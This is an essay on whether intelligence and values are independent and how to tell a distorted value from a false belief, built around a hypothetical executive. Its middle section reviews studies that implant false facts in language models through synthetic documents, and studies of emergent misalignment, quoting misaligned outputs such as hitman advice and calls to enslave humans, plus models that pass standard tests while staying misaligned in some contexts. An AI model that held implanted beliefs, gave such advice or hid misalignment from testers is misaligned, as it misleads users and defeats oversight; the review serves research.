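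Part of Taylor's argument is that minds don't divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with thought, and values, which thought doesn't change. Her example comes from logical induction, a method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements that haven't yet been proved or disproved. Some statements can never be proved or disproved from the starting axioms, so no amount of calculation forces their probabilities to a particular figure. But the probabilities still move as the method finds connections with other statements. Reasoning settles beliefs about arithmetic and is supposed to leave final goals fixed, but it changes these probabilities without settling them. Taylor suspects that much of what we call values is like this.

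Taylor's other main argument is that an agent has to state its goal in terms of what it thinks exists. Someone who wants water can learn that it is made of hydrogen and oxygen and still want it, because the new description only adds detail. But if someone wants "the room behind the kitchen" and learns that there are two, they have to choose which one they want. Taylor thinks large advances in knowledge are often more like the second case, and she knows of no satisfactory general rule for restating a goal in the new terms.

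As a young accountant, the executive may have thought of the share price, the owners' wealth and the firm's prospects as one thing. They usually rose and fell together, and she wanted them all to rise. Later she learned how they can move separately.

| Event | Quoted number | Owners' wealth | Firm's prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten old shares become one new share | Ten times higher | Unchanged | Unchanged |
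| The firm pays its owners a large dividend | Lower by about the amount paid | Unchanged, since they now hold the cash | Worse, if the firm had a good use for the cash |
| A rival buys the firm at a high price and closes it | Higher, until the shares stop trading | Higher | Gone |

A hypothetical question about one of these events might reveal that she had cared about the owners all along. She would then have learned something about herself without changing her goal. But her earlier thoughts and habits may fit all three columns equally well. In that case there was no answer for her to discover, and by choosing one she makes her goal more definite than it was. She wouldn't have made that choice without learning more about shares, but what she learned doesn't tell her which column to choose.

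Her choice could change what she does about the plant. If she settles on the quoted number, she will skip the overhaul as before. Suppose she instead settles on the firm's prospects, and thinks that skipping the overhaul would set them back by the equivalent of 4 points, while doing it would improve them by 3. With a weight of ten, that favours the overhaul by 70 before she counts any injuries. The plant becomes safer, but her value is still distorted, because she would accept an extra injury elsewhere for anything over half a point of better prospects.

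A defender of the orthogonality thesis can accept most of this. Bostrom mentions that an agent whose picture of the world changes may restate its goal in the new terms, and a careful agent would try to lose as little as possible. The weak version of the thesis also still holds, because an executive could learn everything about finance and still want the number on the screen. Her goal is easy to restate, since the stock exchange publishes the number every day. Obliqueness is a bigger problem for vaguer goals, such as running a successful company. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are only about three degrees from the diagonal, but she admits it is unclear what the figure would measure.

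Unlike the realist's argument, this kind of pressure works even if the executive doesn't care about being right about value. She can agree that safety matters more and carry on as before. But when the board asks whether to pay a dividend, she has to decide which quantity she wants to be high, and she can do that without thinking about the workers.

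## What happens when a distortion is trained into a language model?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers can copy a model, change one copy on purpose, and ask both the same questions. Nobody can run a similar experiment on an executive by multiplying the weight she gives the share price by ten and comparing her forecasts with the ones she would otherwise have made. Researchers usually change the model by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a chosen set of examples.

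Researchers have to infer what a model believes from what it writes, how it carries out tasks, and patterns in its internal activity.

### Implanting a false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) began with a detailed description of a world in which a false belief they wanted to give a model was true. In one world, bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They used a language model to turn the description into thousands of news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They tried 24 false facts, usually one at a time.

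The researchers first tested whether the belief spread. They asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, to describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and to estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. The fine-tuned models mostly answered as if the false fact were true, except with the most absurd facts. A false law of gravity even affected one model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

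The researchers then challenged the belief by telling the model that its training had included something false and that it should rely on common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the false claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Most of the implanted beliefs survived, and the fine-tuned models often defended them with details from the documents. As a comparison, the researchers gave an unaltered model a persuasive instruction to treat the false fact as true. That model used the fact in its tasks but often gave it up when challenged, much as someone might go along with a friend's story but refuse to bet on it.

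Longer reasoning did not help either. The researchers implanted six of the false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and told it to look for contradictions with other things it knew. It kept the false beliefs about as often after long reasoning as after short reasoning. In one case it noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. However, the model only repeated itself after about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words), so the result is weak evidence about what a much better reasoner would do.

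Finally, the researchers used probes, simple classifiers that learn to tell true statements from false ones by the activity they produce inside a model. A probe trained on ordinary facts classed most of the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller model and trained probes to tell them apart. The results depended on how plausible the false fact was.

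| Kind of false fact | Example | Under challenge | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Usually survived | Missed all of them |
| Event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually survived | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually survived | Detected them |
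| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed | Detected them |

A probe that detects a false fact does not prove that the model disbelieves the fact. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have been detecting that difference.

The gravity model's behaviour looks compartmentalised. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. It had the right information for one task but not the other, like Jack, who knew which apartment Beatrice Ogden lived in but couldn't say who lived in 23-H.

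A false report about a golfer was easier to implant than a false law of gravity, perhaps because it conflicts with far less of what a model has learned. If so, a belief that the share price matters most should be easy to implant too, since hardly any facts contradict it. But Slocum and colleagues tested only factual beliefs, and list beliefs about what is good or right among the things still to be tested.

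### Choosing against one's own estimate

A model can also estimate accurately and then choose badly. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, had eight of OpenAI's GPT models play an investment game. In each of six rounds, the model chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that paid $10 or lost $10. A good stock paid $10 three times in four, and a bad one once in four. The model wasn't told which kind it had, but it was shown the stock's result after every round.

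The correct probability is easy to work out. Starting from even odds, each gain multiplies the odds that the stock is good by three, and each loss divides them by three. After $k$ gains in $n$ rounds,

$$P(\text{good})=\frac{1}{1+3^{\,n-2k}}$$

If this probability is $p$, the stock's expected payoff is $10p-5$ dollars, which is more than $3 only when $p$ is above 0.8. A single gain brings $p$ to 0.75. A model trying to earn as much as possible should therefore buy the stock only when gains outnumber losses by at least two.

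Before each choice, Zheng showed the models a picture, such as a basketball player smiling or crying, and asked what memories it brought to mind. Zheng told them the picture had nothing to do with the investment, but they still bought the stock more often after cheerful pictures. Zheng sorted the pictures into ten groups from saddest to happiest, and each step up raised the chance of choosing the stock by 1.68 percentage points. Zheng gives the total as 16.8 points, but ten groups have only nine steps between them, which would make it about 15. The models' stated probabilities differed by only about 0.3 points between the saddest and happiest groups, which could be chance, and they stayed close to the correct figures.

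Timing explains part of the contrast. The models made their choice soon after seeing the picture, but gave their probability only after seeing the round's result. When Zheng asked for the probability straight after the picture, the picture affected it slightly. The models' choices also often differed from what their own probabilities implied, even when there were no pictures.

The memories seem to matter more than the pictures. When the same picture prompted a more cheerful memory, the model was more likely to buy the stock. The effect was weaker in the GPT-5 models, the most advanced ones Zheng tested, and when a model's stated confidence in its estimate was higher.

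This differs from the executive's problem. She decided to skip the overhaul because of her estimates and her weights, so a picture of a smiling basketball player shouldn't change her decision. Zheng's models had the same instructions about earning money whichever picture they saw, but the picture interfered with the step from estimate to choice. The experiment shows that a model can estimate accurately and still choose badly, even without a distorted value.

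### Telling a model what its answer is for

In another experiment with financial text, telling a model what its estimate was for changed the estimate. Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, transcripts of calls in which large American companies discuss their results with investors. They asked it to score each firm's business sentiment from −1 to 1. In half the trials, they added one sentence saying that they would use the score to predict the firm's share returns.

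They then checked how well the scores predicted returns. Each month they compared the fifth of firms with the highest scores to the fifth with the lowest. The model's training data ended in October 2023, so it might have learned what happened to share prices before then, but not afterwards.

| | Gap in monthly returns before the cutoff | Gap after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose not mentioned | 1.07% | 2.24% |
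| Purpose mentioned | 1.55% | 2.27% |

Mentioning the purpose improved the predictions only for months before the model's training cutoff. If the improvement had come from a more careful reading of the transcripts, it should have continued after the cutoff. The score seems instead to have reflected information in the training data about events after the transcripts.

The researchers asked GPT-5, which produces written reasoning, to score First Republic Bank for April 2023. When they didn't tell it the purpose, it based its score on what the bank's managers had said and gave 0.3. When they did, its reasoning mentioned the bank's failure on 1 May, after the month had ended, and it gave −0.55.

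Hinting at the purpose, by touching earlier in the conversation on whether sentiment scores predict returns, changed the scores about as much as stating it outright. Telling the model to check its own reasoning for hindsight reduced the effect by roughly 45 per cent. Google's Gemini 2.5 showed a similar pattern.

Knowing the purpose moved First Republic's score down, towards what actually happened, so this is not the kind of wishful thinking people show. The model's beliefs may not have changed either. "Business sentiment" is vague, and someone who knows that a score is meant to predict returns could reasonably take it to mean a forecast. Similarly, if we asked the executive how cheerful a rival's results call had sounded, she might tell us what the rival's share price did next.

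The two experiments don't conflict. Zheng asked for a probability the model could calculate from a few results, whereas Cao and colleagues asked for a score with no exact answer. People's hopes also seem to affect their estimates more when the evidence is open to interpretation.

Zheng found something similar after fine-tuning copies of GPT-4o-mini on invented financial news. A copy trained on good news chose the stock 59 per cent of the time, and one trained on bad news chose it 34 per cent of the time. Even invented restaurant reviews had an effect, with 51 per cent choosing the stock after good reviews and 42 per cent after bad ones. Zheng then had the models trained on financial news rate real headlines as good (1), uncertain (0) or bad (−1) for a firm's share price. The good-news model averaged 0.20 and the bad-news model averaged −0.41, so in this case the training distorted judgements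 as well as choices. The models disagreed more about ambiguous headlines than about those with precise figures.

### From insecure code to bad advice

Narrow training can also change how a model behaves in areas the training didn't cover. Researchers call a model misaligned when it acts against what its developers and users intend. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported that GPT-4o became misaligned on many subjects after it was trained to write code with security flaws without telling the user. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes that experiment and several that followed.

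The training set contained 6,000 coding tasks, each answered with flawed code and no comment. The researchers then asked the model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. It told one user who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a hitman, and in other answers it said AI should enslave humans. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time after the same training.

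Training on secure code did not have this effect, and training on the same flawed code didn't either when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. So the code alone can't explain the change. Betley and colleagues suggest that the change comes from the intention the examples imply, since someone who secretly gives a customer unsafe code probably means harm.

Researchers later studied why the effects of training spread and whether they can be kept narrow. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes models that gave bad medical advice but behaved normally on other subjects, because training penalised them for changing their answers elsewhere. The similarly titled *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) reports that the general solution is more stable and more efficient than the narrow one, which would explain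 why ordinary training tends to reach it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the training schedule to look for a narrow solution. They found no strong example that fitted the training data equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

Even without a penalty, the distortion spreads unevenly. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how similar 822 test questions were to the training data, using the internal activity each produced in the model before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the models tended to give worse answers to the more similar questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and "evilness". That figure may make the effect look more consistent than it is, because Li and colleagues averaged the questions in groups and reported the layer of each model where the correlation was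 strongest. They also found that changing the format of the training data without changing its content, for instance by rewriting medical advice as code, roughly halved the misalignment.

This sensitivity to format makes it harder to say that the models have acquired new values. An executive who showed concern for the share price only when questions came in a certain format would hardly seem to care about it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but much of the effect came from a difference in answer length.

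The newest comparison also found large differences between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 is the worst possible. The models' averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two most recent models changed least, though the training method may have reached less of Qwen3.8-27B because of its unusual design. The results also show that a short test can miss a real change. The models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the original eight questions but had become more discriminatory by 0.18.

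*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that apparent cures can also hide the problem. It tested mixing harmless examples into the bad training data, training the model on good conduct afterwards, and inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts ask for the bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. With each method, models could pass the standard tests and still be broadly misaligned in certain contexts. Their conduct changed with the situation, whereas in the executive's access table only the information available to her did. It is as if she cared about safety whenever anyone asked about it but forgot it when the maintenance budget came up.

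### Has the model's value changed?

A model that recommends a hitman in one answer and enslaving humanity in another has no obvious goal, and Betley and colleagues describe its behaviour as diffuse and not goal-directed. The executive, by contrast, consistently pursues one goal.

One popular explanation is that the training strengthens something like an evil character, which the model then plays. Betley and colleagues cite several studies that found patterns of internal activity corresponding to such a character, and changing these patterns changed how misaligned the models were. Li and colleagues doubt that the explanation is general. Their fine-tuned models behaved worse on questions closer to the training data, but models that were only instructed to play an evil character did not. The patterns also differed between datasets. Removing the pattern they had found in a model trained on insecure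 code made a model trained on bad medical advice worse.

The fine-tuned models do keep most of their abilities, as the executive does. In the tests by Domingues and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B had the second-largest increase in bad behaviour, but its average score on science questions, arithmetic and following instructions fell by only 1.7 percentage points. It also gave many more false answers to factual questions. It may have come to believe these answers, or it may have given them despite knowing they were false.

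*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) offers some evidence for the second possibility. Training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. Adjusting the trained model's internal activity in a direction linked to honesty in the original model then raised its honesty score to 79.4 per cent and reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 24.2 per cent. The training had evidently not destroyed whatever the model uses to answer honestly. But the adjustment made the model more honest than it had been before the training, so the result doesn't show what the misaligned model believed without the adjustment.

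None of these experiments gave a model one excessive value and then tested its forecasts about the thing it overvalued. To do that, researchers could start from the method that implanted the cake temperature. They could fine-tune one copy of a model on documents in which a high share price matters more than anything else, and another on documents that give it its proper weight, with the same facts about markets in both sets. They could then compare the copies' forecasts of prices and injuries, and their decisions about the overhaul.

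## Can behaviour show whether the value or the belief is distorted?

In such an experiment, the researchers would know which copy had the distorted value because they had put it there, but anyone judging an executive has to infer from her actions whether her value or her belief is distorted.

Suppose the head of another firm faces the same decision about an overhaul. He gives the share price its proper weight, but he puts the chance of five injuries at 20 per cent when it is 60 per cent, so he expects skipping the overhaul to cause one injury instead of three. Skipping it is then worth 5.5 − 5 = 0.5 to him, and doing it is worth −4.5, so he skips it because of his false belief. The executive also skips it, but her belief is true and her value is distorted. A board that sees only two neglected plants can't tell who has the false belief and who has the distorted value.

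Many other people would make the same choice. If someone gives the price $w$ times its proper weight and expects $x$ injuries from skipping the overhaul, skipping is worth $5.5w-5x$ and the overhaul is worth $-2w-2.5$. That person will skip it whenever

$$w>\frac{2x-1}{3}$$

Someone who skips the overhaul may give the price its fair weight of 1 and expect fewer than two injuries, or correctly expect three injuries and give the price a weight above about 1.7. They could also be wrong about both, for example by giving the price three times its proper weight and expecting four injuries.

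Watching more decisions doesn't always help. Suppose the plant managers keep proposing cost cuts that would each raise the price by a known amount but leave a hazard that might injure five people. The executive, who thinks each hazard has a 60 per cent chance of causing an accident, accepts any proposal that raises the price by more than 1.5 points. So does someone with fair weights who puts the chance at 6 per cent. Their decisions depend only on the ratio of the chance of an accident to the weight given to the price, so they will agree however many proposals we watch.

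Beliefs can be hard to infer from behaviour even when we know what someone wants. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) estimates people's beliefs from their choices between two options, and points out that people with quite different beliefs can make identical choices. For example, someone who exaggerates all the evidence by the same factor will still always judge correctly which of two possibilities is more likely. Random slips in people's choices can help, because people slip more often when the options seem nearly equal, but in practice it can be hard to separate the slips from the beliefs.

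The fault may also lie in the agent's attention or defaults, rather than in the value or the belief. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that how often people choose one thing over another isn't enough to separate how much they value each from how much attention they pay and what they do by default. For any proposed values, some set of defaults will fit the choices exactly. The executive may skip overhauls partly because the firm has always skipped them unless somebody objected.

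### Measuring belief with bets

Frank Ramsey proposed a way to work out both a person's credences and her utilities from her preferences, assuming that she maximises expected utility. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* sets out his steps. He starts with a proposition that doesn't matter to her in itself and that she thinks is as likely to be true as false. An example is that a coin will land heads, if she doesn't mind whether a prize goes on heads or on tails. The coin can then be used to measure her utilities. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst 0, anything she likes exactly as much as a toss between them has utility 0.5, and anything she likes exactly as much as a toss between that and the best has utility 0.75.

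With this scale, we can measure her credence in anything else. Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, states the rule. Find a middling outcome $m$ that she would exchange for a gamble giving a good outcome $b$ if some event $E$ happens and a bad outcome $c$ if it doesn't. Her credence is then

$$P(E)=\frac{u(m)-u(c)}{u(b)-u(c)}$$

Suppose the executive and the optimist each value every dollar equally, and we offer each of them a ticket that pays $100 if skipping the overhaul leads to injuries. The executive would exchange hers for no less than $60, and the optimist for no less than $20. Dividing these amounts by $100 correctly gives their credences, 60% and 20%.

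Neth shows that the rule fails for people who dislike risk. His character Bob knows that a coin is fair but will pay only 10 cents for a bet that wins a dollar on heads, so the rule gives him a credence of 0.1. Neth proposes learning how the person treats known chances, then correcting for it. If the executive counted every chance as its square, she would pay $25 for a $100 bet on a coin and $36 for the ticket on injuries. Someone who had worked out this habit from the coin and other lotteries could take the square root of 0.36 to recover her credence of 0.6.

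Savage's theorem lets us separate a person's beliefs from their values using their choices, but only if we assume that each prize is worth the same to them whatever happens. Under that assumption, preferences among acts that satisfy his axioms fit exactly one set of probabilities, together with utilities that are fixed except for their scale.

*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) examines what happens without that assumption, using a case Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, so she wants to know what he thinks of her chances. A decision theorist offers him bets to find out, but his bets also depend on how her death would affect him.

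| If his wife died, Mr Smith would | What his bets seem to show |
|---|---|
| Enjoy money half as much | He thinks she is more likely to live than he really does |
| Stop caring about money | He is certain she will live |
| Become more cautious with money | Which events he thinks likelier depends on the size of the prize |
| Prefer to have less money | He thinks an impossible event is likelier than her death |

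The theorist can tell that something is wrong in the last two rows, because Mr Smith breaks one of Savage's axioms there, but in the first two he satisfies them all. Suppose he thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving, but he would enjoy money half as much without her. He will then value a bet that pays $50 if she lives the same as one that pays $100 if she dies, and the theorist will wrongly conclude that he gives her a two-thirds chance of surviving.

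Choices alone cannot show which is distorted, because they depend only on the product of a state's probability and the utility of a prize in that state. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) explains that we can make money matter more in one state, lower that state's probability to match, and leave every choice unchanged. *The shape of incomplete preferences* concludes that the usual assumption of constant utility is "ultimately arbitrary and untestable".

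Savage replied to Aumann that we should describe the outcomes more fully, so that "$50 and she has died" and "$50 and she has lived" are different prizes. Baccelli objects that Savage's method would then need Mr Smith's preferences about impossible acts, such as one that gives him "$50 and she has lived" even if the operation kills her.

Some economists estimate only the product of value and believed probability, because it is enough to predict many choices. But a board has to know which of the two to correct. A safety report might be enough to correct the optimist's belief, but it wouldn't help the executive, whose distortion is in the value.

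### An agent who may be irrational

Economists and computer scientists have many ways to infer what people want from a series of choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how researchers estimated what Danish car buyers wanted under a very high car tax, then used the estimates to predict what would happen under a lower one. These methods assume that people do what they expect to be best for them. Even under that assumption, different goals can fit the same behaviour, and it is harder still to tell which goal is right if people may also be irrational.

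Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all of the agent's biases, so the optimist's false belief would belong there. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, even if we already know exactly what the agent would do in every situation. The proof takes one line, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce the observed behaviour regardless. All of these descriptions fit the executive's decisions equally well:

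| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| A high share price, ten times too much | She plans well |
| A fair balance of price and safety | She plans well but underestimates accidents |
| Nothing | She would do the same things whatever she wanted |
| To do exactly what she does | She always does what she wants at that moment |
| A low share price and many injuries | She always picks the worst plan by her own standards |

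Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest description doesn't help, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the description. The third and fourth descriptions are among the simplest possible, since they need little more than a record of her behaviour. The fifth is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses both her goal and her way of choosing. A description that most people would find sensible is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that they only conjecture that a sensible description is longer, and that a program's length depends on the programming language.

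Nobody would take the fifth description seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is because people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that we can't have learned them from behaviour alone.

Researchers can make some progress by assuming that people make only a few kinds of error. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) limits these to errors such as false beliefs and giving in to temptation. In one example, someone chooses a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. The program still assigns a 59 per cent probability to the person preferring the café, because one of the walks looks like a trip to the café that ended when the person passed the doughnuts. In another example, someone takes a long way round to the café.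 She may be avoiding the doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles without knowing that the noodle shop on her route was closed. Her walk fits either explanation, and human judges also gave several explanations for similar walks.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar approach to language models playing repeated games. It estimates their preferences together with habits, such as repeating the last move or looking only one step ahead, because a habit can look like a preference.

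### What charity assumes

The best-known normative assumption is the principle of charity, which comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson's *Mental Events*. He argues that we can't assign beliefs to a person one at a time, because her actions depend on all her beliefs and desires together. An interpreter therefore looks for an account that makes her "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", as the interpreter understands truth and goodness. Davidson thinks we have no alternative, since we can make sense of someone's mistake only if she is right about a great deal else.

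A charitable interpreter has to compromise to explain the executive's decision. If she believes the truth about injuries, her weight must be above 1.7, and if her weight is fair, she must expect fewer than two injuries. The interpreter could also attribute some error to both, giving her a weight of 1.3 and an expectation of 2.4 injuries. Davidson accepts that there may be several such compromises and no objective reason to choose one over another.

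All three readings are too charitable to her. An interpreter who looks for the smallest fault that explains the decision will never infer a weight of ten. A charitable reading also depends on the interpreter's own values, so a board that overvalued the share price as much as she does would see nothing to explain.

Later evidence can correct a charitable reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that any particular belief we assign to someone is open to revision, although the principle of charity is not. The entry also says Davidson compares rival interpretations to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. That comparison doesn't fit the executive and the optimist, because they will behave differently from each other once somebody tells them the true figure.

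### Telling them both the figure

Suppose a safety inspector tells the optimist and the executive to expect three injuries, and both believe it. Skipping the overhaul is now worth −9.5 to the optimist, so he does the overhaul. The executive already expected three injuries and still skips it. This test assumes that both people choose what they expect to be best by their own values, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies. Few boards would object to that assumption, though.

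The test can also measure how much weight someone gives the price. If the inspector keeps raising the figure, someone who gives the price its proper weight will change her decision at two injuries, while the executive will not change until 15.5. We learn much less if the inspector gives only one figure. Someone who gave the price 1.5 times its proper weight and expected one injury would also do the overhaul on hearing the figure of three, although both her belief and her value had been wrong.

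New evidence may not show whether an agent's value or belief is distorted, so the inspector has to give the agent the probability itself. Suppose Mr Smith thinks his wife has an even chance of living but would enjoy money half as much without her. A second surgeon gives her a two-thirds chance and would enjoy money equally either way. Both treat $50 if she lives as equal to $100 if she dies. Then a scan gives a result that is three times as likely if she is going to live than if she is going to die. Mr Smith's odds that she will live go from 1:1 to 3:1, and the second surgeon's go from 2:1 to 6:1. Both now treat $50 if she lives as equal to $300 if she dies. If they had instead been told that her chances were even, and had accepted it, only the second surgeon's bets would have changed.

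The test fails if the optimist doesn't believe the inspector. If he hears "three" and settles on 1.9, he will still skip the overhaul, and the board will wrongly conclude that he doesn't care enough about injuries. To avoid this, the board could ask each of them how many points on the share price would justify one certain injury. The executive would accept anything over half a point, and the optimist would want more than five. But no decent board would offer this choice for real, so it would have to rely on what the two say they would choose.

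The executive has a reason to lie. A board will probably forgive a bad estimate more readily than indifference to injuries, so on hearing the figure she could act shocked and order the overhaul. By her own weights, ordering it is as bad as a fall of 6.25 points in the share price. It would still be worth doing if she thought the price would fall further under her successor. Decisions she doesn't expect anyone to examine would be better evidence.

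### Bets and studies

The board could instead offer both the $100 ticket on injuries, since the executive should pay up to $60 for it and the optimist only up to $20. But if an accident would upset the executive so much that a dollar would then be worth only a sixth as much to her, she too would pay only up to $20, and the board would mistake her for an optimist because she cared about the workers.

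The executive can also affect whether the ticket pays. Baccelli describes an archer who gets $100 if he misses a target. His willingness to take the bet reveals little about his skill, because he can miss on purpose. A ticket that pays when workers are hurt likewise gives the executive a reason to let them get hurt. A bet on a similar plant at another firm would avoid this problem, though she may think more clearly about other firms than about her own. And if she knows why the board is offering the ticket, she can refuse it in order to seem optimistic, which costs her little unless the stakes are high.

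Baccelli thinks the best remedy for the problem of changing utilities is a method from the economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler. They would ask Mr Smith to compare imaginary lotteries over outcomes such as "$50 and she has died", with the chances stated in advance. His answers would show how much money would matter to him in each case, and the theorist could then work out his credences from his ordinary bets. The method still can't give an exact credence if he would stop caring about money altogether. It also requires him to compare situations in which he would have different beliefs, and nobody can give him that choice. Baccelli concludes that solving the problem requires preferences that go beyond choices.

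The board could also watch which studies the executive and the optimist pay for. The injury study is worth nothing to the executive because no result would change her decision. It is worth 3 to the optimist because he would do the overhaul if he learned that people would be hurt. If the study costs one point on the share price, only the optimist would buy it.

This test fails when the optimist is too confident. For someone with fair weights who gives the accident a probability $q$ below 0.4, the study is worth $15q$ points, so he won't give up a point for it if he thinks the chance is less than one in fifteen. An extremely false belief then leads to the same choice as a distorted value. The executive might also buy the study because reporters cover accidents, or because she wants the board to see her buying it.

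### When beliefs and values are not separate

All these tests assume that each person stores a credence and a weight separately, and that a test can change one without changing the other. *Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023), an essay from the AI company Conjecture, argues that people's values, beliefs and ways of deciding are tangled together, and that separating them takes work. In its example, someone proposes a tool and a colleague questions whether it would be useful. The proposer's belief that it would be is mixed up with liking his own ideas, and he has to separate the two before he can consider the criticism fairly.

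The essay offers everyday examples but no experiments, and it casts doubt on models that add a new correction for every human bias. Evans and colleagues add such corrections, and their program explained people's behaviour much as human judges did, though the test covered only short walks to lunch. But there is some evidence that values and beliefs are tangled together, since people who read essays about whether capital punishment is wrong in itself also changed their beliefs about its effects.

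If the optimist's beliefs and values aren't separate, telling him the figure may change his values as well as his forecast. Before the inspector came, he may have had only a vague feeling that the plant was fine and that repairs were a waste of money. When he hears that three people will probably be hurt, he has to decide, perhaps for the first time, how much an injury matters. He then orders the overhaul, and the board concludes that his value was sound all along, although he may have formed it during the test.

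The board might notice this if it used more than one test. Suppose that before the inspector came, he was willing to pay $60 for the ticket on injuries but still planned to skip the overhaul. If he values money the same way whatever happens, his bet shows that he already expected three injuries, and his plan to skip the overhaul then means his weight was above 1.7. But when the inspector tells him to expect three injuries, he does the overhaul, so his weight must be below 1.7. No single credence and weight can explain both the earlier plan and the later decision. Either the inspector's visit changed what he values, or he already knew the figure and had never used it when deciding about repairs.

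## Must a rational mind be consistent?

If an optimist's bets don't fit his plans, the board can notice the mismatch. But the executive's decisions about the overhaul all fit one credence and one weight, so the board could compare them for years without finding a contradiction.

Decision theorists usually spell out consistency as a set of axioms. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that we can describe an agent as maximising expected utility if, and only if, her preferences satisfy these four:

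| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent |
| Transitivity | If she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z |
| Independence | If she prefers X to Y, she still does when the same chance of getting Z instead is added to both |
| Continuity | If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when the risk of Z is small enough, and refuse when it is large enough |

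The executive scores every option as ten times the change in price minus five times the number of injuries. Anyone who ranks options by their expected score satisfies all four axioms, so both the executive and her colleague, who uses fair weights, satisfy them. The essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* illustrates this with pizza toppings. There are at least six consistent ways to rank them, and logic can't show that pineapple tastes better than mushroom.

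Even sensible people may have inconsistent preferences. Someone might take a certain $1 million over an even chance of $3 million because she couldn't bear to end up with nothing. She might also take a one-in-three chance of $3 million over a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first with a one-in-three chance of nothing added to both, so she violates independence, which requires that such an addition not change her preference.

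A person who gives the price absolute priority would at least violate continuity. Suppose injuries matter to him only when they break a tie. He prefers an unchanged price with nobody hurt to an unchanged price with one person hurt, and he prefers either to a one-point fall with nobody hurt. Continuity then requires him to accept some tiny risk of the fall to spare the worker, but he won't accept any. The executive doesn't violate continuity in this way, because she would do the overhaul if she expected sixteen injuries.

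### Paying to end up where you started

Consistency might still matter for competence, if inconsistent people do badly by their own standards. The usual argument that they do is the money pump, and Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an example in which a dean has three contracts on his desk.

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
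| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

You prefer A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs only a little money. But you prefer C to A, because C pays so much more. You arrive with an offer of A. The dean lets you swap it for C if you slip him $20, then C for B for another $20, then B for A for a third. You now have the contract you came in with and $60 less. (In Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, the same thing happens to someone whose preferences among three Californian cities go in a circle, and who spends the money on taxis.)

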